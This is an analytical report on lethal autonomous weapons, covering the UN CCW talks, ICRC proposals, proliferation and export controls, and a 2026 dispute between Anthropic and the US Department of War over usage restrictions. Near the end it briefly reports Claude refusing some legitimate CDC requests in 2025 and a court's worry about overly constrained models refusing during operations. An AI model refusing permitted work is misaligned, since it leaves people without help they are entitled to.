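Singapore's objection is harder to answer. It shares the aim of binding rules, but says a premature treaty would hardly be effective if the states best able to develop and use these weapons did not join. The Philippines replied in part that the issue concerns every country, so the great military powers should not be the main ones deciding it. That is a good argument for giving every country a say, but it doesn't show that Russia or the United States would change its behaviour.

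The history of the CCW counts against the claim that general law is always enough. Governments already had a general rule against weapons that cause unnecessary suffering when they prohibited blinding lasers in 1995, but they decided that a specific ban would be clearer. The comparison is limited because a blinding laser is one kind of weapon with one prohibited effect, while autonomy is a feature that can appear in a missile defence gun, a mine or a drone over a town.

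Existing law probably forbids the worst uses, such as releasing a weapon that attacks anyone it sees in a busy town. It gives much less guidance on attacks that might be lawful, depending on the time, the place and the quality of the software. These are the cases where new rules would be most useful, and where the September report lost much of its detail.

### Who answers for a mistake?

When an autonomous weapon kills a civilian, it may be hard to find someone a court could punish. A war crime generally requires that someone intended the unlawful result or knowingly accepted it. The commander may have expected the weapon to hit a tank, and the programmer may have tested the software carefully and known nothing about the attack. Many writers call this the accountability gap.

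States that consider existing law sufficient answer that the gap in responsibility is smaller than it looks. A state is responsible for unlawful acts by its armed forces even if no individual is guilty of a crime, and a commander who launches a weapon recklessly can be guilty of one. The Group also agreed that no one can transfer responsibility to a machine. The same difficulty can arise when an ordinary missile malfunctions, and nobody argues that missiles therefore need their own treaty.

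However, a missile's user has usually chosen where it should go, whereas an autonomous weapon can work exactly as designed and still select someone its user never considered. Responsibility is also hard to enforce if investigators cannot find out what happened. Mexico therefore wanted stronger provisions on traceability, to show how a weapon came to attack a target, but the final report dropped the requirement.

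The investigators in Zaporizhzhia were lucky to find drones with readable code. A rule requiring armies to keep usable records of their weapons' decisions would make investigators less dependent on such luck, but only if the armies shared those records. A state accused of a war crime may refuse.

### Ukraine and the argument from military need

Ukraine has a stronger claim to need these weapons than most states, because it is defending itself against a larger army that jams its drones and uses autonomous drones of its own. Andrew Hoskins, who studies AI and war at the University of Edinburgh, says in UNITED24 Media's *Should Ukraine Have to Justify Its Use of Battlefield AI?* that a country facing an existential threat "will use whatever means possible". He expects this to clash with humanitarian law to some extent.

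According to UNITED24 Media, Ukraine has no official policy on AI-driven autonomous weapons, but its defence ministry prohibits fully autonomous operation and requires a human to verify targets in the final stages. This prohibition is hard to reconcile with the former defence minister's statement that Ukrainian forces are testing systems in Crimea that select targets independently. Perhaps the ministry makes exceptions for tests, or perhaps its forces are already doing what the rules prohibit.

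Hoskins also calls the requirement for a human in the loop "nonsensical", because operators are under constant pressure to defer to the machine's speed and authority. The experiments on automation bias support part of this criticism, but they also suggest that a poorly designed check can be improved.

Georgia Hinds, a legal adviser at the ICRC, told UNITED24 Media that the rules need to be clearer. The ICRC's proposals would restrict Ukraine less than a complete ban, because they would allow autonomous weapons to attack objects that are military by nature, including missiles and tanks. Interceptor drones that shoot down Russian attack drones would presumably remain lawful. UNITED24 Media says these interceptors account for nearly 30% of the aerial targets Ukraine destroys, and that some of them, with help from AI, succeed in up to 95% of attempts.

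The proposals would make more difference at the front, where drones often hunt individual soldiers. If Ukraine accepted a ban on autonomous weapons that attack people and Russia did not, only Ukraine would have to keep a pilot involved in every drone attack on people. Ukraine would lose little while its pilots had a working link to their drones, but it would lose more wherever jamming cut that link.

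### The prohibitions that the ICRC wants

The ICRC wants a treaty to prohibit two kinds of autonomous weapon: those that are too unpredictable, and those that target people.

The July draft would have prohibited weapons with unforeseeable effects, which is close to the first of these bans, and required weapons' functions to be adequately predictable and reliable. The final report contains neither provision, although the ICRC says the prohibition had broad support in the Group. The report does require that people can understand a weapon's use and anticipated effects, but this is weaker than requiring reliability, because a commander could understand that a weapon often makes mistakes.

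The ban on targeting people would be a larger change. The ICRC proposed prohibiting autonomous weapons "triggered by the presence, proximity or contact of one or more persons". The wording closely follows the definition of an anti-personnel mine in the 1997 treaty banning them. The ban would also cover any weapon whose target profile represents a person. A weapon that targets tanks would remain lawful, even though it may kill the crew, because its target profile represents a vehicle.

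The ICRC gives several reasons for the ban. It finds it hard to imagine realistic fighting in which such weapons would not create a serious risk of unlawful attacks. They would endanger civilians, as well as soldiers who are wounded or trying to surrender. Armies might also pass the weapons on to police forces, which are generally allowed to use lethal force only as a last resort. The ICRC also worries that armed groups and criminals could acquire them.

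The ICRC's position is hardest to defend for a trench line that civilians have left, where even mediocre software would mostly pick out fighters. Russia's general argument is strongest there, because a commander could limit the weapon to that area under existing law. But the software would still have to spare soldiers who were surrendering or could no longer fight.

The ICRC would also restrict the remaining autonomous weapons to targets that are military by nature. To illustrate the danger of allowing other targets, it describes a civilian bus that carried soldiers for a while but returned to ordinary service before the strike. Earlier drafts included this restriction, but it was dropped even before the final session.

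Such a restriction would have prohibited the attack in Zaporizhzhia by Russian drones trained to target propane tanks at a petrol station, because the tanks are not military by nature. Nobody would have needed to argue about who bought fuel there. Existing law already protects a petrol station unless its use or another particular circumstance makes it a military objective. A clearer rule would make a violation easier to prove, but an army that ignores existing law may ignore that rule too.

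### What governments have agreed outside the CCW

Governments have also made several legally non-binding political commitments on military AI. The United States announced its Political Declaration on Responsible Military Use of Artificial Intelligence and Autonomy in February 2023, and more than 50 states have endorsed it, though Russia and China have not. Endorsing states promise, among other things, to test military AI, train the people who use it and be able to shut down systems that behave in unintended ways. The declaration covers all military uses of AI, from logistics to weapons, but does not ban any weapons.

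The Netherlands and South Korea started another process, the summits on Responsible AI in the Military Domain (REAIM), which produce voluntary texts. Such texts are easier to negotiate than treaties, but REAIM's have lost the support of major powers. About 60 states, including the United States and China, supported a call to action at the first summit, in The Hague in 2023. China did not endorse the "blueprint for action" from the second, in Seoul in 2024. At the third, in the Spanish city of A Coruña in February 2026, only 35 of the 85 countries present signed the final declaration, and neither the United States nor China did.

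The United States and China have also discussed the subject directly. In 2024 Presidents Joe Biden and Xi Jinping agreed that humans should control decisions to use nuclear weapons. In November 2026 Presidents Donald Trump and Xi discussed AI more broadly in Shenzhen. Catherine Thorbecke reports in *The AI arms race has a new front* (2026) that Trump spoke of a need for "joint guardrails" without giving details, while China said in its account of the talks that AI should stay "always under human control". The US Treasury secretary, Scott Bessent, said the leaders had agreed that humans must always be involved in military decisions made with AI. But Voice of America reported that no written statement released after the talks included that agreement.

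The two accounts may not mean the same thing. The American delegation in Geneva had rejected the term "human control" in March, and Bessent spoke only of humans being "involved". A commander who chooses an area and a type of target before launch is involved in the decision, even if nobody can stop the weapon afterwards. China's phrase sounds stricter, but China's 2022 working paper would ban very few weapons. Both governments could therefore keep developing most of the autonomous drones they want without contradicting what they said in Shenzhen.

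## Would a treaty limit proliferation, including to non-state actors?

A treaty could make factory-built autonomous drones scarcer if the main producers joined it, but it would do much less to stop an armed group from adding targeting software to drones it already owns. Governments have spent little negotiating time on proliferation. The Geneva drafts mostly cover how armies should use the weapons, and the one paragraph that would have restricted manufacture and transfer was dropped in September 2026.

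### Proliferation in the UN texts

The earliest agreed wording on proliferation is in one of the expert group's 11 guiding principles from 2019. Under it, states that develop or acquire these weapons should consider the risk of proliferation and of acquisition by terrorist groups, but it does not specify what they should do about those risks.

The General Assembly has named the problem more directly. In the preamble to its December 2023 resolution, it expressed concern about proliferation "including to non-State actors", and a year later it added "unauthorized recipients". But a preamble only gives the Assembly's reasons for acting, and none of the resolutions' main requests concerned proliferation.

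The GGE on LAWS rolling text of December 2025 had 25 numbered paragraphs. Only one dealt with making or transferring weapons. That paragraph covered weapons that cannot comply with humanitarian law, and was later deleted. The draft let states keep the minimum number of these weapons needed for training and developing countermeasures, provided they destroyed them afterwards. It applied to civil wars as well as wars between states, but never mentioned terrorists or armed groups by name.

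Turkey, Israel and Russia asked for the paragraph to be deleted, according to the United Nations transcript of the debate on 2 September 2026. Turkey argued that humanitarian law governs the use of weapons, and that governments ban manufacture or transfer only in treaties written for that purpose, such as those on chemical weapons and anti-personnel mines. Israel thought the subject fell outside the CCW's expertise. Yet two CCW protocols, to which both Russia and Israel are parties, already restrict transfers. The 1995 protocol on blinding lasers prohibits transferring those weapons to any state or non-state entity, and the mine protocol, as revised in 1996, allows transfers of mines only to states and authorised state agencies.

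Russia also called the paragraph nonsense because states must review new weapons anyway, and a proper review would stop an unlawful weapon before production. That assumes every state conducts such reviews honestly.

Other states supported the aim but not the wording. France, Sweden and South Korea wanted to protect research on countermeasures, since the version under discussion no longer included the December draft's exception. South Korea, supported by Canada, also suggested removing acquisition and transfer, the parts that matter most for proliferation. The chair deleted the whole paragraph the next day but said it could become part of future negotiations, according to the United Nations transcript of that session.

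Even intact, the paragraph would have left a large gap, because it covered only weapons that cannot comply with the law. Drones that attack only tanks can comply, so a government could have built a million of them and given some to a militia without breaking this rule.

India proposed a rule that would have closed much of this gap. It wanted states to promise not to transfer any lethal autonomous weapon to terrorists or non-state armed groups, and to keep records to trace each weapon throughout its life. India argued that the usual worries about autonomous targeting apply even more to groups that intend to kill civilians. It also said that non-state actors do not have to comply with humanitarian law. In fact, the law does bind organised groups fighting in an armed conflict, though many ignore it. When the chair presented his revised draft the following day, he did not list India's proposal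 among the main changes. Armenia had asked that states considering a transfer assess the risk that the weapons would be used for serious violations of humanitarian law, and take measures to prevent their diversion to unauthorised users. It regretted that the new text did not address the issue.

Russia wanted to restore a sentence from 2019 about considering the risks of proliferation and of terrorists acquiring the weapons. It was therefore willing to accept a duty to consider these risks, but not the proposed limit on transfers.

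Another clause in the December draft could have applied to individuals, by requiring states to "prevent and suppress violations" by people, or on territory, under their jurisdiction. The United States objected that states have no obligation to suppress violations by other states or other parties to a conflict. Turkey wanted the clause to cover only a state's own territory, which could exclude land it controls abroad. Switzerland saw no reason for concern, because the wording came from the CCW's mine protocol. The chair later adjusted the clause to reflect states' differing obligations, and it was still in the draft of 3 September.

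His outline of the adopted report appears in the United Nations transcript from the following week. It includes responsibility and accountability, the subject under which that clause had appeared, but has no heading for proliferation. Most of the final week was spent on legal reviews, testing, predictability and the role of the human, which all concern armed forces that already have the weapons.

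### Whom would a treaty bind?

A treaty directly binds the states that join it, and it applies to most people through the criminal laws those states pass to carry it out.

| User of the weapon | What would restrict them |
|---|---|
| State that joins the treaty | The treaty |
| State that stays outside | Existing humanitarian law, and any treaty rule that becomes customary law |
| Armed group in a civil war in a member state | The treaty, if it covers internal conflicts, and national criminal law |
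| Criminal gang outside an armed conflict | National criminal law |
| Lone attacker in peacetime | National criminal law |

The CCW originally applied mainly to wars between states. In 2001 its parties amended Article 1 so that the convention and its existing protocols would also apply to internal armed conflicts, where "each party to the conflict" must obey them. The amendment excludes riots and isolated acts of violence, and many states have not accepted it. A new protocol can set its own scope, so negotiators would have to decide again whether to cover internal conflicts.

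Armed groups have no vote on a treaty and may see no reason to respect it, but some make commitments of their own. Geneva Call, a Swiss humanitarian organisation, has persuaded more than 50 groups to sign pledges against anti-personnel mines. Such pledges are most likely to appeal to groups that want international recognition or depend on local civilians, and would have little appeal for Islamic State.

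Criminals are even harder to reach through the CCW. Humanitarian law applies only in armed conflict, and lawyers disagree about whether the violence of Mexican cartels qualifies. Moyes (2019), of the campaign group Article 36, criticised the guiding principles for stressing that humanitarian law applies to autonomous weapons without mentioning the limits on where and when it applies. He thought this made the principles look comprehensive even though they narrowed the discussion. The principles do not address, for example, a drone attack by a gang in a country at peace.

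National law already forbids murder and, in most countries, unauthorised explosives. A treaty could also require states to criminalise building or possessing an autonomous weapon, which would let police intervene before an attack. But a hobby drone that follows people is legal and useful for filming sport, so prosecutors would usually need evidence of explosives or of a plan to hurt someone. With that evidence, they could often rely on existing law.

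### What has the Security Council done?

The Security Council can impose duties on all UN members, including those that would never join a treaty on autonomous weapons. Resolution 1373, adopted after the attacks of 11 September 2001, requires every state to eliminate the supply of weapons to terrorists. In Resolution 2370, adopted in 2017, the Council condemned the flow of arms, drones and their components to Islamic State, al-Qaeda and their affiliates, and urged governments to disrupt the networks that supply them.

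The Council's Counter-Terrorism Committee continued this work with non-binding texts. In the Delhi Declaration of October 2022, it expressed concern about terrorists' growing use of drones and promised to develop guidance. It followed with the Abu Dhabi guiding principles of December 2023, which advise governments on assessing the threat, regulating drones and cooperating with industry. These texts concern drones in general, so they would cover autonomous ones, but they add no special duties for the software that makes a drone autonomous.

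Binding measures have also failed to keep drones away from the groups they target. The Houthis have been under a UN Security Council arms embargo since 2015 but have used Iranian-developed drones in large numbers, though Iran denies arming them. JNIM, the al-Qaeda affiliate in the Sahel, has been under UN sanctions since 2018 and attacks with off-the-shelf drones. A new rule would need to work against both the state help that the Houthis relied on and the ordinary commerce that JNIM mostly used.

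Security Council Resolution 1540 of 2004 could be a model for going further. It obliges every state to pass and enforce laws against non-state actors making, acquiring or using nuclear, chemical or biological weapons. A similar resolution on autonomous weapons would bind every state as soon as it was adopted. The permanent members might accept it more readily than a treaty because it would restrict armed groups rather than their own forces. But a government that secretly arms a group, or does not consider it terrorist, could ignore the resolution or interpret it narrowly.

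### Would a ban keep the weapons out of mass production?

The most promising argument for a treaty, made by Stuart Russell, is that it could prevent mass production even if the software spreads. An individual might still convert a few drones, just as a chemist might make a little poison, but an attack with tens of thousands of drones would require an industry.

The argument that a treaty would limit proliferation is strongest for a weapon that has no other purpose. An explosive palm-sized drone like those in the film "Slaughterbots" would need its own production line, and a ban that closed such lines would leave an armed group with nothing to steal or buy. But armies already buy piloted attack drones by the million, and a ban on autonomous weapons would leave the factories that make them running. Even if no factory made autonomous weapons, a loss of 1% of the 3 million drones that Ukraine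 produced in 2025 would be 30,000 drones.

A ban could still keep reliable targeting software scarce. Armies pay for labelled combat images, tests in bad weather and repeated retraining, which few armed groups could afford. If states stopped that work, a group would have to rely on general models and much less testing. The benefit would shrink with every country that continued. Unlike a stolen mine, a stolen program can be copied, so a group could use it on any number of compatible drones.

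A treaty's effect on proliferation would also depend on what it banned. The ICRC's proposed ban on autonomous weapons that target people would make it illegal to "develop and use" them, but does not mention stockpiling or transfer. It would also allow autonomous weapons against tanks. Turning an anti-tank drone into an anti-personnel one requires new software if the drone uses a fixed detector, but might require only a different description of the target if it uses a vision-language model. Factories could therefore lawfully mass-produce anti-tank drones that a later owner could use against people.

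### Chemical weapons, mines and blinding lasers

The Chemical Weapons Convention of 1993 has 193 parties and the strongest inspection system of any of these treaties. Inspectors have verified the destruction of more than 72,000 tonnes of declared chemical agents, the last of it in 2023. Large national arsenals have mostly disappeared, and terrorist attacks with nerve agents have remained very rare. Two years before the convention took effect, the Japanese cult Aum Shinrikyo attacked the Tokyo underground with sarin. The cult had trained chemists, plenty of money and its own production plant, but the attack killed little more than a dozen people.

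Chlorine, an industrial chemical used to purify water, was much harder to control. International investigators found that Syrian government forces had used it as a weapon after Syria joined the convention, and Islamic State used it too. The convention bans chlorine as a weapon but cannot keep it out of civilian hands. Commercial drones and open-weight models resemble chlorine more than sarin. Software is even harder to control because an attacker needs new chemicals for each attack but can copy a program for free.

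The Mine Ban Treaty of 1997 is a closer comparison, since an anti-personnel mine also strikes without anyone choosing the victim. About 160 states have joined, but Russia, China, the United States and India never did. Members have destroyed more than 55 million stockpiled mines, the number of producing countries has fallen from over 50 to around a dozen, and the open trade has almost ended. This is the best evidence that a treaty can greatly reduce factory supply without the great powers.

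Armed groups responded by making their own mines, which still injure and kill large numbers of civilians. War has also weakened the mine ban treaty. Russia has laid mines across Ukraine, and in 2025 Estonia, Finland, Latvia, Lithuania and Poland, which all border Russia, began to withdraw. The comparison may not hold for autonomous drones. Unlike drones, mines have no civilian version, so a customs officer who finds one knows it is a weapon. Homemade mines are also usually cruder than factory-made ones, while a homemade autonomous drone could run the same software as an army's.

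Governments banned blinding laser weapons in 1995, before armies had deployed them widely, and no army is known to have used them on a large scale since. The ban covers weapons designed to blind permanently, not every laser that might injure an eye, and ordinary lasers have spread. The US aviation authority received about 13,000 reports of people pointing lasers at aircraft in 2023. Armies also gave up little by accepting the ban, because they had other ways to disable an enemy. Software that lets drones operate despite jamming is far more useful to them, and Russia and Ukraine are already using or testing it.

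In each case, the treaty limited weapons that states made for themselves more than it limited improvised versions made from civilian goods. A ban on autonomous drones would probably have the same result, but improvised drones might be nearly as good as military ones.

### The same drone with different software

Arms inspectors can count missiles and measure chemical stocks, but they cannot always distinguish an autonomous drone from a piloted one by its hardware, because both can have the same body, camera and onboard computer. A software update could make a warehouse of piloted drones autonomous the day after an inspection.

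The UN characterisation depends on what a system is capable of doing, which makes this problem harder. If that means present capability, an update can change the number of autonomous weapons in a warehouse overnight. If it includes what a drone could do after an update, it might cover almost any drone with a camera and a good computer. EJIL: Talk! warns that a literal reading of "capable" could also cover sensors and other equipment that are not weapons, because they might contribute to an attack.

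Inspectors could examine the software, but governments and companies guard it closely. Turkey said for the record in September that nothing in the report should require it to share source code or training data, according to the United Nations transcript. A country could also show inspectors one program and use another in combat.

Mark Gubrud and Jürgen Altmann, two physicists, proposed a different method in 2013. Armies would keep a record of every attack instead of opening their weapons to inspection. It would work roughly as follows:

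1. The army records what the operator saw, who authorised the attack and when.
2. A computer calculates a hash from the record. This is a short code that would no longer match if anyone altered the file.
3. The army gives the hash to an international body but keeps the record secret.
4. If someone later questions the attack, the army shows the record to investigators, who check it against the hash.

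A match proves that nobody has changed the record since the army deposited the hash, but the record may have been false from the start, and the person who pressed the button may not have thought about the target. An army could also leave autonomous attacks out of its records. Jamming makes omissions easier to excuse, because a drone that loses its link and then explodes may leave no complete record. Armed groups would not keep such records.

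Experts can inspect wreckage without relying on the attacker's honesty. In Zaporizhzhia, the investigators could read the computers of drones that had failed to explode. A country that has been attacked can invite foreign experts to do the same, and the accused state would not have to admit them to its territory. The UN Secretary-General can already send a team to investigate alleged chemical attacks in a similar way.

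Examining recovered drones is better at exposing mass use than small attacks. Suppose investigators recover a readable computer from one in every 100 autonomous drones. If an army launches 300, the chance of recovering at least one readable computer is 1 − 0.99³⁰⁰, or about 95%. If an armed group launches ten, the chance is about 10%. If encryption or automatic erasure reduced the recovery rate to one in 1,000, the chance for the army's 300 drones would fall to 26%. Even with readable code, investigators could not always tell whether the software or a person had picked the target on that flight.

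The Geneva texts contained much weaker checks. The December draft required states to have "effective internal mechanisms" for investigating possible violations, and the chair later clarified that this meant incidents involving a state's own weapons. Russia still objected to the clause as interference in its internal affairs. Pakistan supported it and pointed out that investigations depend on tracing how a weapon behaved. The final report dropped traceability.

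A treaty can be useful even if verification is weak. The Mine Ban Treaty relies mostly on annual reports by its members and monitoring by campaigners, and the blinding laser protocol has no inspectors. But countries that trust such a treaty may give up weapons that a dishonest rival keeps. The Biological Weapons Convention has no inspection system either, and the Soviet Union ran a vast secret weapons programme after joining it.

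### A treaty without the main military powers

The Stockholm International Peace Research Institute (SIPRI, 2025) predicted that governments would have to decide at the end of 2026 whether to extend, adapt or replace the talks under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW). They extended the talks that November. *Geneva talks on autonomous weapons end with minimal consensus* (Ziegler, 2026) describes this as the barest agreement. Løvold concludes that states serious about protecting people from these weapons must now act outside these talks.

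They could first try to force a conference under Article 8 of the CCW. Stop Killer Robots' *Taking the next step, protecting humanity* (2026) explains that a state or group of states would send a written proposal to the UN Secretary-General, who would ask all parties for their views. If at least 65 agreed, a conference open to every state would follow. The 70 parties that were ready to negotiate in September are only five more than required, and some might not want to overrule Russia in this way.

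The General Assembly is the other obvious place to begin negotiations. *Politically unacceptable, morally repugnant, and should be banned* reports that the Secretary-General recommended it in 2024 as the most inclusive forum, with a "wide substantive scope". That scope would help with proliferation because negotiators could address police forces, criminals and terrorists as well as armies at war. States could also settle the text by majority vote.

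Such a treaty would probably lack the countries best placed to supply the weapons. Russia and the United States oppose binding rules. Turkey, which makes the Kargu-2 and supplies drones abroad, said in September that the Group's work should not become a step towards a binding instrument. Countries that joined could refuse to buy the weapons, prosecute people who build them and stop their own companies from contributing, but they could do little about a Russian factory that sold to a government outside the treaty.

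Supporters hope that the stigma created by a treaty would influence even countries that don't join. The ban on anti-personnel mines offers some evidence for this. The United States never joined it but exported almost no such mines for decades, until it agreed in November 2024 to send some to Ukraine. The 2017 treaty banning nuclear weapons is less encouraging, since no nuclear-armed state has joined. Autonomous drones may be closer to nuclear weapons in this respect, because the governments that have them think they need them, although drones are far cheaper and more countries could build them.

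Transformer's *A false choice risks undermining action on autonomous weapons* argues that the debate suffers from treating a binding treaty as the only question facing governments. One alternative to that approach would be a separate ban on transfers to non-state actors, which could follow the precedent of the mine protocol and leave states free to disagree about their own armies' use of these weapons. Russia and India say they worry about terrorists acquiring them, so the ban might attract countries that would reject a broader treaty. It would be weakest against governments that arm groups abroad. Iran, the source of the Houthis' drone technology, is not a party to the CCW.

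## What could slow the spread?

Governments and companies can make autonomous drones harder to get, but no single measure works against every user. Export controls have forced Russia to buy electronics through middlemen but have not cut off the supply. AI companies can stop people from using models on company servers, but not from running a model they have already downloaded. Controls on explosives probably do most against lone attackers and much less against armed groups, which capture munitions from armies. Physical defences stop drones no matter who launched them, but they protect only the places where someone has paid to install them.

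### Export controls on components

An export control requires a company to get a government licence before it sells certain goods abroad. Sanctions prohibit business with particular countries, companies or people. After Russia invaded Ukraine in 2022, 39 countries, including the United States, Japan and South Korea, formed a coalition to coordinate their controls. IISS's *Tracking the Components of Missiles and UAVs Used by Russia in Ukraine* (2025) cites a count of more than 16,000 restrictions on Russia by January 2024, but reports that many of the parts in Russia's missiles and drones are still foreign-made.

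The 705 AI-related components that Bondar counted for CSIS give a more detailed picture:

| Type of component | Number recovered | Share from companies headquartered in the US |
|---|---|---|
| Processors | 465 | just under 57% |
| Memory and storage | 122 | about 69% |
| Sensors | 118 | about 38% |

Together these shares come to about 56% of the total. The figures show whose products Russia obtains, not who sells them to Russia. They may exaggerate how much AI the drones use, because Bondar included every processor that could in theory run it. The data come from Ukrainian military intelligence, which publishes a list of the foreign parts it finds in Russian weapons. By August 2026 the list included 5,816 parts from 202 weapons systems, according to TechRadar's *Ukraine claims it found over 5,000 foreign-made components*.

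Western AI-related components reach Russia mainly through China, although Chinese companies made less than 9% of the AI-related components themselves. Albright and Faragasso, in *Russian Company Elmak Procures High Priority Items for Russia's War Efforts*, traced more than $5 million of Western electronics to a single Russian trading company. Almost all of it came through China, and over 90% of the items were in the top tier of goods that the United States and the EU ban for export to Russia. India has not joined the sanctions, so Indian companies can legally sell Russia equipment that American or European ones cannot. CEPA's *Western Chips Power Russia's War* stresses that Western parts in a Russian drone do not prove that Western companies sell to Russia, because the trade is opaque and goods easily pass through third countries.

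Parts sent by indirect routes can reach drone makers within months. Ukraine's sanctions commissioner, Vladyslav Vlasiuk, said that Shahed drones used in late March 2026 contained American parts made in late 2025, according to Militarnyi's *US Components Found in Shahed Drones Within Months of Production*. Some of the foreign parts were counterfeit, but most were genuine.

Some evidence indicates that the controls have an effect. UNITED24 Media's *Western-Made Parts in Russian Drones* compares a drone from 2026 with one recovered in Kyiv in February 2025 and finds that Chinese products had replaced some of the simpler Western parts. This suggests those parts had become harder or more expensive to get. But Russia reportedly planned to build 11,000 strike drones in one month of 2026, so any shortages have not prevented mass production.

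Controls work best on goods that are large, rare and made by a few companies, such as the machines that produce advanced chips. The computer on a small drone is none of these. The onboard computers for all the Molniya-2 drones Russia launches in a month would fit in a small van. Manufacturers of farm robots, security cameras and laboratory equipment buy the same computers in much larger numbers.

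China could probably restrict the supply of small drones more than any Western government could, because its factories make most of the world's small motors, batteries and camera drones. In 2023 it began requiring export licences for some drones and parts, and prohibited exports of civilian drones for military use. Ukrainian manufacturers complained of shortages and higher prices. But Russian designs such as the V2U still use Chinese motors and batteries, and China has shown little interest in cutting off Russia's supply.

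All of this concerns states. An armed group in the Sahel may need only a few dozen drones, which it can buy from traders who supply photographers and farmers, and a lone attacker in a rich country doesn't have to import anything.

### Nvidia and checks on buyers

Nvidia, the American chipmaker, stopped shipping to Russia in March 2022, but its small computers have kept turning up in Russian drones, including a Shahed, a V2U and a reconnaissance drone in the data that Bondar used. Nvidia confirmed that it had made the computers recovered in Zaporizhzhia, but this does not identify the seller who let them reach Russia. The company sells such products mostly through distributors, to universities, robotics companies and hobbyists, and a manufacturer usually knows little about what happens after the first sale.

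Several proposals would extend that knowledge:

- Distributors could have to identify the final user of large or unusual orders, as banks have to identify their customers.
- Sellers could share warnings about suspicious buyers, so that a trader rejected by one distributor could not simply go to the next.
- Manufacturers could record which serial numbers they sold to whom, and investigators could then trace a computer from the wreckage back to its first buyer.
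- Sales contracts could prohibit resale to Russia. The EU has required such a clause for some sensitive goods since March 2024.

Tracing seems the most useful of these, because each recovered drone could expose a supplier. It would come too late to stop the attack, and a supplier can close one company and open another, but rebuilding a supply route takes time and money. Identity checks would be harder on honest customers. A seller can't tell a student buying one computer for a robot from an attacker buying one for a weapon, so checks can realistically catch only large orders.

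The Chip Security Act, a bill introduced in the US Congress in 2025, would require advanced AI chips to have a way of verifying their location. It targets data-centre chips worth tens of thousands of dollars each. A similar requirement for cheap computers would cost more relative to their price and would be hard to apply to equipment that normally works offline.

Bondar calls limiting Russia's access "a large and complex policy challenge" and makes five recommendations to the US government. All five are about developing American drones faster, not about checks on buyers.

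### Company rules on weapons

AI developers can restrict how people use their models by training the models to refuse certain requests, running software that detects harmful use, and prohibiting certain uses by contract. A federal court described these three methods in a case discussed below. All three can work when the model runs on the developer's own servers, because every request passes through those servers.

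OpenAI prohibits using its services to develop or use weapons. When it cut off an engineer who had connected ChatGPT to a motorised rifle, the rifle's voice interface stopped working because it depended on OpenAI's servers. But ChatGPT had only turned spoken requests into commands for the motors, and many smaller models can do that.

Developers can also refuse whole groups of customers. Amodei (2026) writes in *Statement from Dario Amodei on our discussions with the Department of War* that Anthropic, the company he runs, gave up several hundred million dollars in revenue by barring firms linked to the Chinese Communist Party. This kept its Claude models from those firms, but they could still use Chinese or open-weight models.

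Companies also change their voluntary rules, which last only as long as a company is willing to turn down military business. OpenAI dropped its general prohibition on military use in January 2024 but kept its ban on weapons uses. Google removed a pledge not to build AI for weapons in February 2025. *AI Giants Work Hand-in-Hand With the Pentagon, Contracts Reveal* (Biddle, 2026) describes close ties between the US military and OpenAI, Anthropic, Google and xAI, based on records that The Intercept sued to obtain.

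### Anthropic and the US Department of War

In 2026 the US government penalised a developer for keeping such a rule. The Department of War, as the Trump administration calls the Department of Defense, had been using a special version of Claude under terms that prohibited lethal autonomous warfare and mass surveillance of Americans. In the autumn of 2025 it asked Anthropic to allow "all lawful uses" instead. Anthropic agreed to drop most of its restrictions but kept those two. The US District Court for the Northern District of California's *Order on Cross Motions for Summary Judgment* (2026) sets out what happened next:

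- On 9 January 2026 Secretary of War Pete Hegseth ordered that every AI contract include an "any lawful use" provision.
- On 24 February Hegseth gave Anthropic three days to agree. Otherwise he would declare the company a supply chain risk, or possibly use the Defense Production Act to compel it to provide its models without restrictions.
- On 26 February Amodei publicly refused.
- On 27 February President Trump ordered all federal agencies to stop using Anthropic's products, and Hegseth announced the designation.

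Amodei wrote that partially autonomous weapons, like those in Ukraine, are vital to defending democracy, and that fully autonomous ones may prove critical too. But he objected that the most advanced AI systems were "simply not reliable enough" for fully autonomous weapons and that proper safeguards did not yet exist. He said Anthropic had offered to help make the systems more reliable but that the department had not accepted.

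Hegseth called Anthropic's concerns "understandable" in the February meeting but said no supplier could hold a veto over the department. In public he accused the company of trying to "seize veto power over the operational decisions of the United States military". Under Secretary Emil Michael gave the department's formal justification in a four-page memo. He argued that Anthropic's terms would constrain the military beyond what the law requires, and that the company might disable or alter its model during a war. Michael later said Anthropic's leaders had expected the department to phone them in real time for permission to make an exception. Judge Rita Lin found no evidence in the record that Anthropic had sought any control over operations beyond its usage policy.

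The two sides may have disagreed less about current weapons than about who decides which uses are allowed. Pentagon officials said the disputed uses were already barred, according to Fox News' *US leverages AI to target Iran’s missile cities*. The American directive does not prohibit autonomous weapons, so the officials may have meant weapons with no human judgment. In any case, a department can change its own policy more easily than a contract with a supplier.

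Two courts have reached opposite conclusions, partly because Hegseth used two different laws:

| | District court in California, 27 August | Appeals court in Washington, 25 September |
|---|---|---|
| Result | Struck down one designation, Trump's ban and Hegseth's order to contractors | Upheld the other designation, 2–1 |
| Was it retaliation for Anthropic's views? | Yes, in violation of the First Amendment | No |
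| Was the security risk convincing? | No, because Anthropic cannot reach a model once the military has it | Yes, because an overly restricted model might fail during an operation |

The courts focused on somewhat different risks. Lin was mostly concerned with sabotage, and found it undisputed that Anthropic could not access, change or shut down a deployed model. *US appeals court upholds Pentagon's blacklisting of Anthropic* (Defense News, 2026) reports that the appeals court's majority worried about "overly constrained AI models shutting down unexpectedly". A model can refuse a legitimate request even if its developer doesn't interfere. In 2025 the commercial version of Claude refused some requests from the CDC, the US public health agency, until Anthropic and its partners fixed the problem. However, the military can test a model for such refusals before using it.

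After the California ruling, Michael said Anthropic was still a designated risk for the department and its suppliers (Washington Examiner, *Pentagon confirms Anthropic remains a ‘supply chain risk’ despite court ruling*). On 13 October, Anthropic asked the full appeals court to reconsider the Washington decision, arguing that it exposes American companies to punishment for refusing Pentagon demands (Law360, *Anthropic Urges DC Circ. To Revisit Defense Supply Risk Ban*). The court had apparently not responded by 20 November, when Morse (2026) predicted it would probably agree to rehear the case (*The D.C. Circuit Curbed Pro-executive Panels Before. Is Anthropic’s Case Next?*).

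Meanwhile, the department turned to other suppliers. OpenAI announced an agreement with the Pentagon within hours of the February break. Vincent (2026) reports in *DOD poised to move all classified AI workloads off Anthropic by October* that the department plans to replace Claude in all its classified work. Anthropic's restriction therefore kept its own models out of one possible use but did not stop the US military from pursuing that use with another company's models.

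The restriction was also hard to enforce while the contract lasted. Lin described it as purely contractual, since Anthropic could not see what the military asked Claude or block any use by technical means. The restriction would have little direct effect on small drones, because models of Claude's size are too large to run on their onboard computers. The dispute matters more for systems that plan missions or direct many drones from a server.

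### Why company rules do not reach downloaded models

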